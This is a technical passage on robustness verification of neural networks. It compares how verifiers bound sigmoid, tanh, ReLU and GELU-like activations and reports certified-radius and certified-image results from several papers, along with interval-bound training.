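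The interval's width matters even more. Around a pre-activation of 1, the distance for tanh is 0.283 at width 2, 0.078 at width 1 and 0.020 at width 0.5. This is close to the quadratic dependence on width noted in the first section. Saturation only helps if the whole interval lies on a flat part of the curve. On [−3, 3] both ends are saturated, but the two lines must enclose the entire S-shape and are 0.65 apart.

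ReLU has the loosest lines in the table for intervals that cross zero, but no error for other intervals. So which activation is easier to verify depends on where a network's pre-activation intervals lie and how wide they are, and training determines both.

### The comparison of four activations

For ReLU, Zhang and colleagues used networks that the Fast-Lin team had already trained. For the other activations, they trained new networks, tuning the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) until these were about as accurate as the ReLU networks. As in their comparison with Fast-Lin, they certified 100 images against one random wrong class each, leaving out misclassified images. The table shows the average certified radii.

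| Network | Norm | ReLU | Sigmoid | Arctan | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | ℓ∞ | 0.0258 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 | 0.0118 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.508 | 0.445 | 0.303 | 0.273 |
| | ℓ1 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 2.33 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | ℓ∞ | 0.00114 | – | 0.00055 | 0.00055 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.052 | – | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.91 | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

On MNIST, ReLU's lead over sigmoid is 21% in the ℓ∞ norm but only 2% in ℓ1, and the ranking of tanh and arctan reverses between those norms. Zhang and colleagues left sigmoid out of the CIFAR-10 comparison because its accuracy was much worse. Verification was only about 20% slower for the S-shaped activations than for ReLU.

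The order also changes with depth. The paper's appendix reports more MNIST networks, but it labels the results for S-shaped activations from the table above as four-layer. Its running times also match those of ReLU networks with one layer fewer, so the appendix labels for these MNIST networks are probably one layer too high. The average ℓ∞ radii below are listed with that correction.

| Layers | ReLU | Sigmoid | Arctan | tanh |
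|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0325 | 0.0240 | 0.0230 |
| 3 | 0.0258 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 | 0.0118 |
| 4 | 0.0100 | 0.0202 | 0.0077 | 0.0073 |

At four layers, sigmoid's average radius is twice that of ReLU. If the appendix labels are right after all, sigmoid is already ahead at three layers (0.0325 against 0.0258) and still ahead at four (0.0212 against 0.0100). Either way, ReLU doesn't have the largest average radius at every depth.

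For ReLU, most of the decline probably comes from looser bounds, because the deeper network was no easier to attack. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the ReLU networks, the average size of the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.129 with two layers and 0.130 with four, while the certified radius fell by 70%. They published no attacks on the sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks, so the same comparison isn't possible for those.

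### Rewriting a tanh network with sigmoid

Maximum slope alone does not determine the radius. ReLU, tanh and arctan have the same maximum slope, but tanh's measured radius is less than half of ReLU's. Sigmoid's maximum slope is a quarter of tanh's. A three-layer network has two layers of activations, so with equal weights the layer product would be 4² = 16 times smaller for sigmoid than for tanh, yet sigmoid's measured radius is only 1.8 times larger.

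The shape of the curves can't explain the difference between sigmoid and tanh either. Because tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1, a sigmoid network with weights four times larger between its hidden layers can compute exactly the same function as a tanh network.

The relaxations convert in the same way. If a tanh neuron has the interval [l, u], the corresponding sigmoid neuron has [2l, 2u], and sigmoid's graph there is tanh's graph stretched to twice the width, squeezed to half the height and shifted. This maps chords to chords and tangents to tangents, so CROWN selects matching lines with a quarter of the slope. For example, tanh's upper line on [−1, 1] has slope 0.816, and sigmoid's on [−2, 2] has slope 0.204. The sigmoid network's larger weights exactly cancel the smaller slopes in every layer, so CROWN gives both networks the same margin bound and certified radius.

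Rewriting the trained sigmoid network from the 2018 comparison with tanh would give a tanh network with an average radius of 0.0212 and unchanged accuracy. The lower figure of 0.0118 comes from the particular weights that training found for tanh. Because of the identity between the two functions, sigmoid has no inherent advantage, either in sensitivity or in how tightly CROWN can bound it.

Training can affect sigmoid and tanh networks differently because it acts on the weights, and sigmoid needs larger weights to compute the same function. Weight decay usually penalises the square of each weight, so the penalty on the weights between hidden layers is 16 times as large for the sigmoid version of a tanh network. At equal strength, weight decay therefore pushes sigmoid networks towards less sensitive functions. Initialisation has a similar effect, because a sigmoid network with random weights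 of a given size between its hidden layers starts out like a tanh network with weights a quarter as large. It is unclear which effect mattered more in the 2018 comparison, especially since Zhang and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each activation.

The difference varies between architectures, as it should if it comes from training. Wu and Zhang, in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation* (2021), trained sigmoid, tanh and arctan versions of seven convolutional networks. The table gives the average ℓ∞ radii that their verifier, DeepCert, computed over 100 images.

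| Network | Sigmoid | tanh | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.068 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.103 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| MNIST, 3 residual blocks | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| MNIST, 4 residual blocks | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| MNIST, 5 residual blocks | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Sigmoid's radius is seven times tanh's on the eight-layer network but smaller than tanh's on LeNet-5, an older architecture designed with tanh. These differences can't come from the functions themselves, because tanh(x) = 2 sigmoid(2x) − 1, so a network that uses one can be converted exactly into a network that uses the other. Arctan has no such exact conversion, and its rank ranges from last to first.

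ReLU can't be turned into an S-shaped function by rescaling its inputs and outputs, so its lead over tanh could come from the trained weights, the relaxation or both. The distances between the relaxation's lines don't settle the question, because the lines are closer together for tanh on intervals that cross zero and for ReLU elsewhere. Attacking all four networks would help. If the tanh network withstood perturbations as large as the ReLU network did, its smaller certificate would probably be due only to looser bounds.

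### DeepCert's rule for choosing lines

The rankings also depend on how the verifier chooses its bounding lines. CROWN treats every interval that crosses zero the same way, even if it barely crosses. For tanh on [−3, 0.3], CROWN's lower line passes through the curve's right endpoint and touches the curve at −0.15, where tanh is steep. At −3, the line is at −2.94, while the curve is at −1.00.

DeepCert instead compares the chord's slope with the slope of the curve at each endpoint:

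- If the curve is flatter than the chord at the left end and steeper at the right, the chord is a valid upper line, and the parallel tangent is the lower line.
- If the curve is steeper at the left end and flatter at the right, the chord is the lower line and the parallel tangent is the upper one.
- If the curve is flatter than the chord at both ends, DeepCert uses the same tangents through the endpoints as CROWN.

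On [−3, 0.3] the first rule applies, and the lower line reaches only −1.54 at the left end.

In Wu and Zhang's tests, this raised the average radius by up to 286% over CROWN and up to 77% over CNN-Cert, an intermediate verifier that already used the chord on one side. Both maxima are for tanh networks in the ℓ1 norm. On networks without residual connections, the ℓ∞ gain over CNN-Cert was about 1% to 21%.

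DeepCert's new lines helped some activations far more than others. On ten images and the eight-layer MNIST architecture, they raised the average ℓ∞ radius by 20% for the sigmoid network, from 0.083 to 0.099, and by 164% for the tanh network, to 0.014. The sigmoid network's radius was about 16 times the tanh network's under CROWN and about 7 times under DeepCert. Each network had the same weights under both methods, so more than half of the ratio under CROWN came from its choice of lines. This is compatible with the identity, because training had given the tanh network weights for which CROWN's lines gave loose bounds. A sigmoid network with the equivalent weights would have had the same problem.

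FROWN, an older alternative, uses gradient steps to search for good bounding lines at each neuron. It did better than DeepCert on the eight-layer sigmoid network, with an average radius of 0.111, but took about 5,200 seconds per image compared with DeepCert's 16. It did worse than DeepCert on the tanh networks.

### Why closer lines can prove less

DeepCert and another verifier, VeriNet, are both designed to keep the lines close to the curve. VeriNet does this by minimising the area between each line and the curve. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet gave the larger average radius on 13 and DeepCert on 7, and most differences were around 1%. The verifier that gave the larger radius on a network also tended to compute narrower intervals for that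 network's later layers.

They also constructed a small network for which closer lines give a worse result. A margin that reproduces their figures is

7·sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) − sigmoid(x₁ − x₂),

where both inputs range from −1 to 1. Each neuron then has the interval [−2, 2]. The bounds in the table come from the exact slopes. The paper prints −0.079 and 0.177 for the first two rows because it rounds them.

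| Choice of lines | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Smallest area at both neurons | −0.08 |
| Tangents at the ends of the interval, at both neurons | 0.16 |
| Tangent at the left end for the first neuron, smallest area for the second | 0.31 |
| True minimum | 0.33 |

As in the earlier ReLU example, the smallest-area lines fail to prove robustness, while tangents at the interval's ends succeed although they lie much further from the curve on average. This is because of the worst input, where both inputs are −1 and the margin is smallest. At this input, the first neuron's pre-activation is −2, the left end of its interval, and the second neuron's is 0, the middle of its interval. The first neuron has the large weight, so its lower line must be exact at −2, and its accuracy elsewhere hardly matters. The second neuron needs a line that is accurate in the middle. Both neurons have the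 same curve and the same interval, so a rule based only on a neuron's curve and interval cannot choose different lines for them.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore define tightness for the whole network. A set of lines is network-wise tightest if no other set gives any output a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound over the allowed inputs. Such a set guarantees the best certificate available from these lines, but finding the set for a network with two or more hidden layers is a non-convex optimisation problem with no known efficient solution.

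The problem is easier with one hidden layer. Any tangent that stays on the correct side of the curve is valid, so the tangent point can be a variable, much like the lower slope that α-CROWN optimises for ReLU. Gradient steps then adjust the tangent points to raise the bound. On a small sigmoid convolutional network for MNIST, this increased the average ℓ∞ radius from 0.0437 with DeepCert to 0.0706, and the time per image from 0.06 to 0.56 seconds.

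For deeper networks, the NeWise verifier uses a fixed rule that keeps each neuron's output range exact. When a neuron's input interval covers both bends of the S-shaped curve, NeWise uses the tangents at the two endpoints as bounds. This choice is provably network-wise tightest if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input affects all first-layer neurons in the same direction. Under these conditions, every neuron reaches its minimum at the same input, so only the ends of the intervals matter.

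Plain interval bound propagation also gives exact output ranges for such networks, for the same reason, so the guarantee is less impressive than it sounds. Few ordinary networks meet the condition, and the CIFAR-10 networks trained to meet it were only about 40% accurate.

The paper's headline gain of 251% is in the standard deviation of the radii across images for one non-negative tanh network, not in their average. The average radius rose by 171%, from 0.0016 to 0.0044. On networks with weights of both signs, NeWise did 1% to 36% better than DeepCert on 11 convolutional networks and 5% to 12% worse on nine fully connected ones.

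### Choosing where the tangent touches

These verifiers differ mainly in where their tangents touch the curve. For tanh on [−1, 3], every touching point from 0.46 to 3 gives a valid upper line. The table compares four of these points.

| Rule | Touches at | Height at −1 | Height at 1 | Height at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the left endpoint (CROWN, DeepCert) | 0.46 | −0.76 | 0.87 | 2.50 |
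| At the unperturbed value, here 0.5 (Ti-Lin) | 0.5 | −0.72 | 0.86 | 2.43 |
| Smallest area (VeriNet) | 1 | −0.08 | 0.76 | 1.60 |
| At the right endpoint (NeWise) | 3 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The curve itself | – | −0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The area under a straight line depends only on its height at the interval's midpoint, so the smallest-area line touches the curve there. Moving the touching point to the right brings the line closer to the curve at the right end and farther from it at the left.

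*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ti-Lin, the verifier in the second row. Where possible, Ti-Lin places the tangent at the neuron's pre-activation for the unperturbed input, so unlike the other rules, it uses some information about the image as well as the interval. Its average radius was up to 64% larger than NeWise's, but its advantage over the better of DeepCert and VeriNet was mostly 1% or less. On an eight-layer sigmoid network for MNIST, for example, the ℓ∞ radii were 0.0443 for Ti-Lin, 0.0439 for VeriNet and 0.0434 for DeepCert. Each average covers only ten test images, so differences this small are weak evidence of which rule is better in general. Ti-Lin's rule does seem more dependable than VeriNet's. On a six-layer sigmoid network, VeriNet's radius was 16% smaller than DeepCert's,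 while Ti-Lin's was slightly larger than DeepCert's.

König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, tune the touching points separately for each verification problem instead of looking for one rule that suits every network. They use two numbers that all neurons share: a starting point for the tangent, and a factor by which the method multiplies that point until the line is valid. An automatic configuration tool, SMAC, tries different pairs and keeps the one that gives the highest lower bound on the margin. Neurons with different intervals still get different tangents, but the search has only two dimensions, however large the network is.

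This improved the lower bound on the margin by 25% on average over the previous state of the art and proved robustness for some inputs that earlier methods had left undecided. The gains of DeepCert, NeWise and Ti-Lin are increases in certified radius, so they can't be compared with this figure. A bound on the margin certifies an input only when it is above zero, so raising it from −4 to −3 is a 25% improvement but still doesn't certify the input. Papers on more recent verifiers, including SLiR from 2026, report how many inputs can be verified, so sigmoid, tanh and newer activations such as GELU can be compared directly.

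## GELU, Swish and other recent activations: the same networks under several verifiers

GELU, Swish and Mish look like ReLU with a rounded corner. They are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large ones, but in between they dip below zero. Their minimums are −0.17 at x = −0.75 for GELU, −0.28 at x = −1.28 for Swish and −0.31 at x = −1.19 for Mish. Each curve is convex around its minimum and concave farther out on both sides, so it has two inflection points, at ±1.41 for GELU and ±2.40 for Swish. LiSHT also has two, at ±1.20, but its minimum is 0, at x = 0.

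When a curve falls and then rises, its values at the ends of an interval may not give its range. Swish is −0.14 at −3 and 0 at 0, but reaches −0.28 in between. The rules for S-shaped activations don't carry over either, because they work only for curves with one inflection point. A pre-activation interval can contain neither, one or both of Swish's inflection points, and each case needs its own bounding lines and a proof that they are valid. Experts have worked out such rules by hand for a few activations. For the rest, general verifiers long relied on splitting the formula into simpler operations.

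### What splitting the formula costs

Mish is x · tanh(ln(1 + e^x)). A verifier without a rule for Mish can split it into softplus, tanh, and a multiplication by x. It bounds each operation with two lines and substitutes these bounds into one another.

On the interval [−2, 2], Mish is easy to bound as a single function. The chord is a valid upper line and the tangent at zero is a valid lower line, and they are 0.85 apart at x = 0. If the verifier bounds softplus, tanh and the multiplication separately, the best lines are 2.43 apart at that point. Splitting softplus into an exponential and a logarithm increases the gap to 2.98. These figures assume that the verifier knows the exact range of every intermediate result, so the gap can be larger in practice.

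Most of the loss comes from the multiplication. The tanh factor ranges from 0.13 to 0.97 on this interval, and x determines its value. But the verifier's lines for the product must be valid for every combination of x and the factor within their ranges, including x = −2 with a factor of 0.97. That combination never occurs, and its product of −1.94 is far below Mish's minimum. At x = 0, Mish is 0, but even if the verifier had the factor's exact value there, 0.6, its lines would still allow anything from −0.74 to 0.74.

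*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) measured the effect on whole networks by comparing AutoLiRPA, a framework that split these activations, with the LinSyn method, which bounds each activation as a whole. *SOL* (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023) repeated the comparison and added a third method. The table gives their results as percentages of correctly classified images. LogLog is the S-shaped function 1 − e^(−e^x). The perturbations have ℓ∞ size 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

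| Network | AutoLiRPA (split) | LinSyn (whole) | SOL (whole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| MNIST, Swish | 34 | 76 | 76 |
| MNIST, LogLog | 0 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3 | 35 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, LogLog | 59 | 69 | 69 |

Every column uses the same weights, so the results differ only because of the verifiers' bounds. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that GELU networks are almost never robust.

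Paulsen and Wang also tested a case where splitting should do little harm. An LSTM, a network for sequences such as sentences, multiplies the sigmoid of one variable by the tanh of another. Because the two factors don't share a variable, bounding them separately doesn't discard a dependence between them. AutoLiRPA certified 93% of the inputs and LinSyn 91%. In an LSTM with LogLog, AutoLiRPA also had to split the nested exponentials, and it certified only 16%, compared with 82% for LinSyn.

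### The tightest lines for one neuron

LinSyn needs only the activation's formula. It samples points on the curve and uses a linear program to find the line that stays above the samples and encloses the least area. The curve may still cross this line between samples, so LinSyn estimates the largest violation and shifts the line up by that amount. The solver dReal then checks the line over the whole interval. If the check fails, LinSyn shifts the line up by another millionth and repeats the check.

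SOL adds a guarantee that the area its line encloses is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest possible. Biktairov and Deshmukh prove that an upper line encloses the least area exactly when it meets the curve's upper hull at the interval's midpoint. The upper hull is the lowest concave function that stays above the curve, like a string pulled tight over it. SOL samples most densely where the line comes close to touching the curve, and stops when the area is provably within the tolerance. It took as little as a quarter of LinSyn's time.

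Tightening SOL's tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ narrowed the networks' final output bounds by only a fraction of 1%, so there is little left to gain from reducing the area at each neuron separately. But as the ReLU and sigmoid examples showed, better bounds on the margin often require lines optimised for the whole network, as in α-CROWN. LinSyn and SOL aren't suited to this, because they would have to re-establish that the lines are valid after every optimisation step.

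### SLiR: fix the slope and compute the offset

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, solve this problem with a method called SLiR. For any slope m, the lowest valid upper line for an activation f on [l, u] is mx + b, with

b = max over x in [l, u] of f(x) − mx.

The minimum of the same expression gives the highest valid lower line. Every slope m therefore gives a valid line, so an optimiser can vary m freely without producing a false proof.

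Paulsen and Wang give the example of Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]. The chord, with slope 0.82, lies above the whole curve, so it is the upper hull, and any other upper line is looser. The lower line can be chosen in several ways. The first row of the table is the line AutoLiRPA gets by splitting Swish into x and sigmoid(x), and the other rows use SLiR's formula.

| Lower line | Slope | Offset | Height at −1.5 | Height at 2 | Height at 5.5 |
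|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From splitting | −0.15 | −0.495 | −0.27 | −0.80 | −1.32 |
| Smallest hull slope | −0.041 | −0.336 | −0.27 | −0.42 | −0.56 |
| Horizontal | 0 | −0.278 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Tangent at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Largest hull slope | 1.063 | −0.370 | −1.97 | 1.76 | 5.48 |
| Swish itself | – | – | −0.27 | 1.76 | 5.48 |

AutoLiRPA's line touches the curve at the left end, so it is as high as a lower line with slope −0.15 can be. But a line through the same point with slope −0.041 is higher everywhere else, so no network could benefit from the steeper one. Similarly, any lower line with a slope above 1.063 is worse than the one in the fifth row. Kern and colleagues prove that, for any activation, the useful slopes are exactly those of the lower hull, the highest convex function that stays below the curve.

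The line in the fifth row encloses the least area with the chord, 5.9 compared with 23.8 for the two lines from splitting. But it is nearly 1.7 below the curve at −1.5, so a flatter line gives a better bound if the margin is smallest at that end. SLiR starts with the slopes that minimise the area, then adjusts them to tighten the output bounds. It keeps the optimisation stable by using a sigmoid to map an unrestricted parameter to the range of hull slopes. When Kern and colleagues allowed the full range of the activation's derivative instead, the number of verified images fell from 86 to 79 for LiSHT and from 32 to 25 for LogLog.

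The offset is easy to compute for sigmoid, tanh and ELU because the maximum of f(x) − mx is either at an end of the interval or where the derivative of f equals m, and a formula gives those points. Swish, GELU and Mish have no such formula, so SLiR encloses the activation between two chains of short line segments before the optimisation starts, and then searches the segments. To prove that each chain stays on the correct side of the curve, SLiR uses the activation's maximum slope, which limits how far the curve can rise or fall between two sampled points. Supporting a new activation therefore requires little more than its formula and a bound on its slope.

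### Six activations under five verifiers

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional networks from earlier work, which have four layers for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. The networks for each dataset differ only in their activation and trained weights. The perturbation sizes are the same as in the LinSyn experiment. The table shows how many of 100 images each verifier certified, with misclassified images counted as failures. The example-guided method comes from Paulsen and Wang's *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (2022) and uses machine learning to predict good lines. AtanSq is arctan(x)² − x.

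| Network | α-CROWN | Example-guided | LinSyn | SOL | SLiR | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LiSHT | 9 | 11 | – | – | 86 | 95 |
| MNIST, Swish | 47 | 74 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| MNIST, GELU | 70 | 70 | 72 | 73 | 75 | 92 |
| MNIST, Mish | 6 | 28 | – | – | 66 | 92 |
| MNIST, LogLog | – | – | 23 | 24 | 32 | 85 |
| MNIST, AtanSq | 3 | 16 | – | – | 25 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 56 |
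| CIFAR-10, Swish | 5 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 14 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 1 | 19 | – | – | 20 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, LogLog | – | – | 27 | 27 | 28 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, AtanSq | 3 | 14 | – | – | 16 | 59 |

The attack bound is the number of correctly classified images for which PGD, a gradient-based attack, found no successful perturbation. No verifier can correctly certify more images than that. A dash means the verifier doesn't support the activation or, for α-CROWN with LogLog, failed with a numerical error.

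The ranking of the activations depends heavily on the verifier. On MNIST, α-CROWN certified 61 more images for GELU than for LiSHT, while SLiR certified 11 more for LiSHT than for GELU. GELU leads under α-CROWN because it is the only one of these activations for which α-CROWN has a hand-made rule. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe the rule in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. If the input interval contains zero, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent whose position the optimiser can adjust. For Swish, which has nearly the same shape as GELU, α-CROWN has to split the formula into parts. The methods that bound each function as a whole certified almost the same number of images for GELU and Swish.

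LiSHT's low figure can't be due to its shape alone, because Swish is a rescaled LiSHT plus a straight line:

Swish(x) = x/2 + LiSHT(x/2).

A verifier bounds the straight line exactly, so Swish on [−2, 2] is as hard to bound as LiSHT on [−1, 1]. The same holds if the verifier splits both formulas into products. Apart from implementation details, the difference between 9 and 47 under α-CROWN must come from the trained networks, for example from weights that give wider pre-activation intervals. On equal intervals, LiSHT would be harder to bound than Swish, as its four times larger curvature suggests. Yet on MNIST, SLiR certified more images for LiSHT than for any other activation. On CIFAR-10, it certified none for LiSHT.

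Splitting also takes time, because each extra operation acts like another layer in the backward pass, and the running time of that pass grows with the square of the depth. For Mish on CIFAR-10, α-CROWN took 76,707 seconds in total and SLiR took 18,806 seconds. But SLiR was slower on most of the other networks, and on MNIST it took up to twice as long as α-CROWN for LiSHT, Swish and GELU.

SOL's lines are already nearly optimal for each neuron, so SLiR's advantage over SOL measures the benefit of optimising the slopes for the whole network. On MNIST, SLiR certified eight more images than SOL for LogLog and two more for GELU, but no more for Swish. On CIFAR-10, the two methods differed by at most one image. Kern and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks may have narrower pre-activation intervals, which would leave less choice of slope.

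### What the gap to the attack bound leaves open

The number of images on which a network is robust lies between SLiR's count and the attack bound. Of the 100 MNIST images, that is 86 to 95 with LiSHT, 76 to 86 with Swish, 75 to 92 with GELU and 66 to 92 with Mish. So the LiSHT network is robust on at least as many images as the Swish network, and on more than the LogLog network, which has at most 85. The ranges for every other pair of activations overlap too much to show which is more robust. The same is true of every pair on CIFAR-10, where the range for LiSHT is 0 to 56.

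An image in the gap may have a successful perturbation that PGD missed, or it may be robust but impossible to certify with SLiR because the relaxation is too loose. The 56 CIFAR-10 images in the gap for LiSHT could be almost all of one kind. Better slopes would help certify only the robust images, and only up to the limit shared by all methods that relax one neuron at a time.

A network's attack bound can be low because the network is inaccurate, even if attacks rarely succeed. LinSyn certified 27 images for the LogLog network on CIFAR-10, which Paulsen and Wang report as 69% of the correctly classified ones. If both results are for the same network and images, as the matching figures suggest, the network classified about 39 images correctly. That is also the attack bound, so the attack succeeded on almost none of them.

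The comparison includes only one trained network per activation and dataset, so some of the differences may be down to chance in training.

Kern and colleagues also tested three activations for which SLiR can compute offsets exactly, in fully connected MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons. At a perturbation size of 8/255, SLiR certified 33 of 100 images for sigmoid, 21 for tanh and 64 for ELU. α-CROWN, which has hand-made rules for S-shaped functions but doesn't support ELU, ranked sigmoid and tanh in the same order, certifying 33 and 20 images. ELU is exactly linear for positive inputs, which makes it easier to bound, but Kern and colleagues trained the ELU network themselves and took the other two from an older benchmark. They also give no attack bounds for these networks, so it is unclear whether the ELU network is more robust or only easier to verify.

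### Bounding several neurons at once

Bounding each neuron separately with lines limits how tight the bounds can be, and the resulting over-approximation grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A verifier can get past this limit by bounding the outputs of several neurons jointly. *PRIMA* (2021) does this for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh by approximating the convex hull of the joint outputs of small groups of neurons.

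*WraAct* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) computes such hulls much faster for general activations. It divides the inputs into regions where the activation looks either S-shaped or like ReLU, approximates the hull in each region and combines the results. It was on average 400 times faster and 150 times more precise than the previous best method, and it needed half as many constraints. It handles groups of up to eight neurons in about ten seconds and can verify one image for a residual network with 22,000 neurons within a minute. It supports sigmoid, tanh, ELU and leaky ReLU directly, but would need to be extended for GELU and Swish.

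A tighter region doesn't guarantee that a verifier will certify more images, because optimising simple bounds can also improve results. Shi and colleagues compared *PRIMA* with α-CROWN on eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, and α-CROWN certified more images on all eight. On one small convolutional tanh network, α-CROWN certified 69 of 100 images and *PRIMA* certified 30.

### Splitting intervals of curved activations

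Branch and bound is the other way to get past the limit. Shi and colleagues extended it from ReLU to general activations in a verifier called GenBaB. A ReLU neuron is always split at zero, but for a curved activation GenBaB has to choose the split point as well as the neuron.

The midpoint of an interval is often a poor place to split it. For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], the tightest pair of lines encloses an area of 5.9. Splitting at the midpoint, 2, reduces the total area to 2.3, while splitting near 0.5 reduces it to 0.8. Swish bends most around zero and is almost straight above 3, so the left piece should be short. GenBaB precomputes a table of the best splitting points for a fine grid of intervals, which takes 82 seconds for GELU. It chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would raise the bound on the margin, using linear bounds saved from the initial pass.

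Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained on adversarial examples, with perturbations of ℓ∞ size 1/255. The table shows how many of 100 images GenBaB certified for networks with four layers of 100 neurons, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Activation | Optimised lines, no splitting | Splitting at the midpoint | Splitting at the best point |
|---|---|---|---|
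| GELU | 44 | 74 | 82 |
| Sine | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Sigmoid | 28 | 57 | 58 |
| tanh | 25 | 48 | 49 |

Splitting more than doubled the number of certified images for sigmoid and nearly doubled it for GELU and tanh. The choice of splitting point mattered most for GELU, where it added eight images.

These figures don't provide a ranking of the activations, because Shi and colleagues left out every image that plain CROWN could certify and every image on which an attack succeeded, so each network was tested on its own set of hard images. Splitting changes only the proof, not the network, so the 82 certified GELU images show that most of plain CROWN's failures on that set came from loose bounds. The same was true for a residual GELU network at 2/255, where the number of certified images rose from 24 to 74.

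The gain shrinks in larger networks, which have more intervals to split, and for larger perturbations, which make the intervals wider. In the network with 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB raised GELU's count from 27 to 39. In the network with 100 neurons per layer, it raised the count from 39 to 65 at a perturbation size of 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

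## Interval bounds and activations with adjustable shape

The verifiers in the last three sections analyse a network after training. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is usually too loose for that, but it takes so little computation that it can run at every training step. The network can then learn weights for which even loose bounds prove robustness. IBP and linear relaxation also work best with different activation shapes. Two lines can tightly enclose any nearly straight curve, however steep, whereas an interval stays narrow only if the curve is nearly flat.

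### How intervals grow

An interval can be described by its midpoint c and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b maps the midpoints to Wc + b and the half-widths to |W|r, where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The signs of the weights don't affect the half-widths because each bound covers the case where every input takes its worst value for that neuron. An increasing activation σ maps [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)], so it multiplies the width by its average slope over the interval. Tanh reduces the width of [2, 3] from 1 to 0.031. It reduces the width of [−0.5, 0.5] only from 1 to 0.92, even though two parallel lines with a vertical gap of 0.019 can enclose the curve there.

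The growth per layer is easy to calculate for a network with random weights. Suppose each neuron has n inputs, and the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average absolute value of a weight is s√(2/π), so a linear layer multiplies the average width by n·s·√(2/π). ReLU then halves it. The reason is that ReLU's output widths on [l, u] and on the mirrored interval [−u, −l] always add up to u − l, and random weights make the two intervals equally likely. The growth per layer is therefore

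(n/2) · s · √(2/π).

He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU, sets s² = 2/n, which gives a growth factor of √(n/π) per layer. At width 1,024 this factor is about 18, which compounds to nearly 4 trillion over ten layers.

A small random perturbation grows far more slowly, because its contributions to a neuron have different signs and partly cancel. Its mean squared size changes per layer by the signal-propagation factor

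χ = n · s² · (mean squared slope).

Here n·s² is the weight variance multiplied by the number of inputs. ReLU has slope 1 for half of the neurons and 0 for the rest, so its mean squared slope is 1/2. He initialisation sets n·s² = 2, which gives χ = 1, so a typical perturbation keeps its size.

A large square matrix of He-initialized weights can increase a vector's length by a factor of at most about 2.8, and ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. No perturbation can therefore grow 18-fold per layer, so most of the interval growth is looseness in the bounds, which comes from ignoring how neurons depend on one another.

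Other activations change the growth rate by a constant factor. If s is chosen so that χ = 1, narrow intervals grow by a factor of √(2n/π) times the ratio of the mean slope to the root-mean-square slope. At width 1,024, this growth factor is 25.5 for an activation with the same slope everywhere and 18 for ReLU. It would be 8 if only a tenth of the neurons had slope 1 and the rest had slope 0. Concentrating the slope in a small fraction of the neurons slows interval growth, but the growth factor is still proportional to √n.

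### An initialisation for intervals

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, choose s so that intervals neither grow nor shrink on average. Setting the growth formula to 1 gives

s = √(2π)/n.

At width 1,024, these weights are 18 times smaller than He weights. But χ falls to π/n, so typical signals also shrink 18-fold per layer. No value of s avoids this tradeoff, because for ReLU the interval growth is always √(n/π) times the typical growth.

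Shi and colleagues therefore combine the initialisation with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's pre-activations to a standard mean and variance. They also add two penalties early in training, one for wide intervals and one for an imbalance between neurons that are on and off. The table shows the effect on a seven-layer convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. All four versions use batch normalisation in every layer, and the figures are averages over five runs.

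| Training | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard initialisation, no penalties | 33.0 |
| Interval initialisation only | 32.4 |
| Penalties only | 33.7 |
| Both | 34.4 |

The initialisation doesn't help by itself. Shi and colleagues suggest that the weak signals harm the early stage of training, when the perturbations are still small and the network mainly has to learn to classify.

### Why training switches ReLU neurons off

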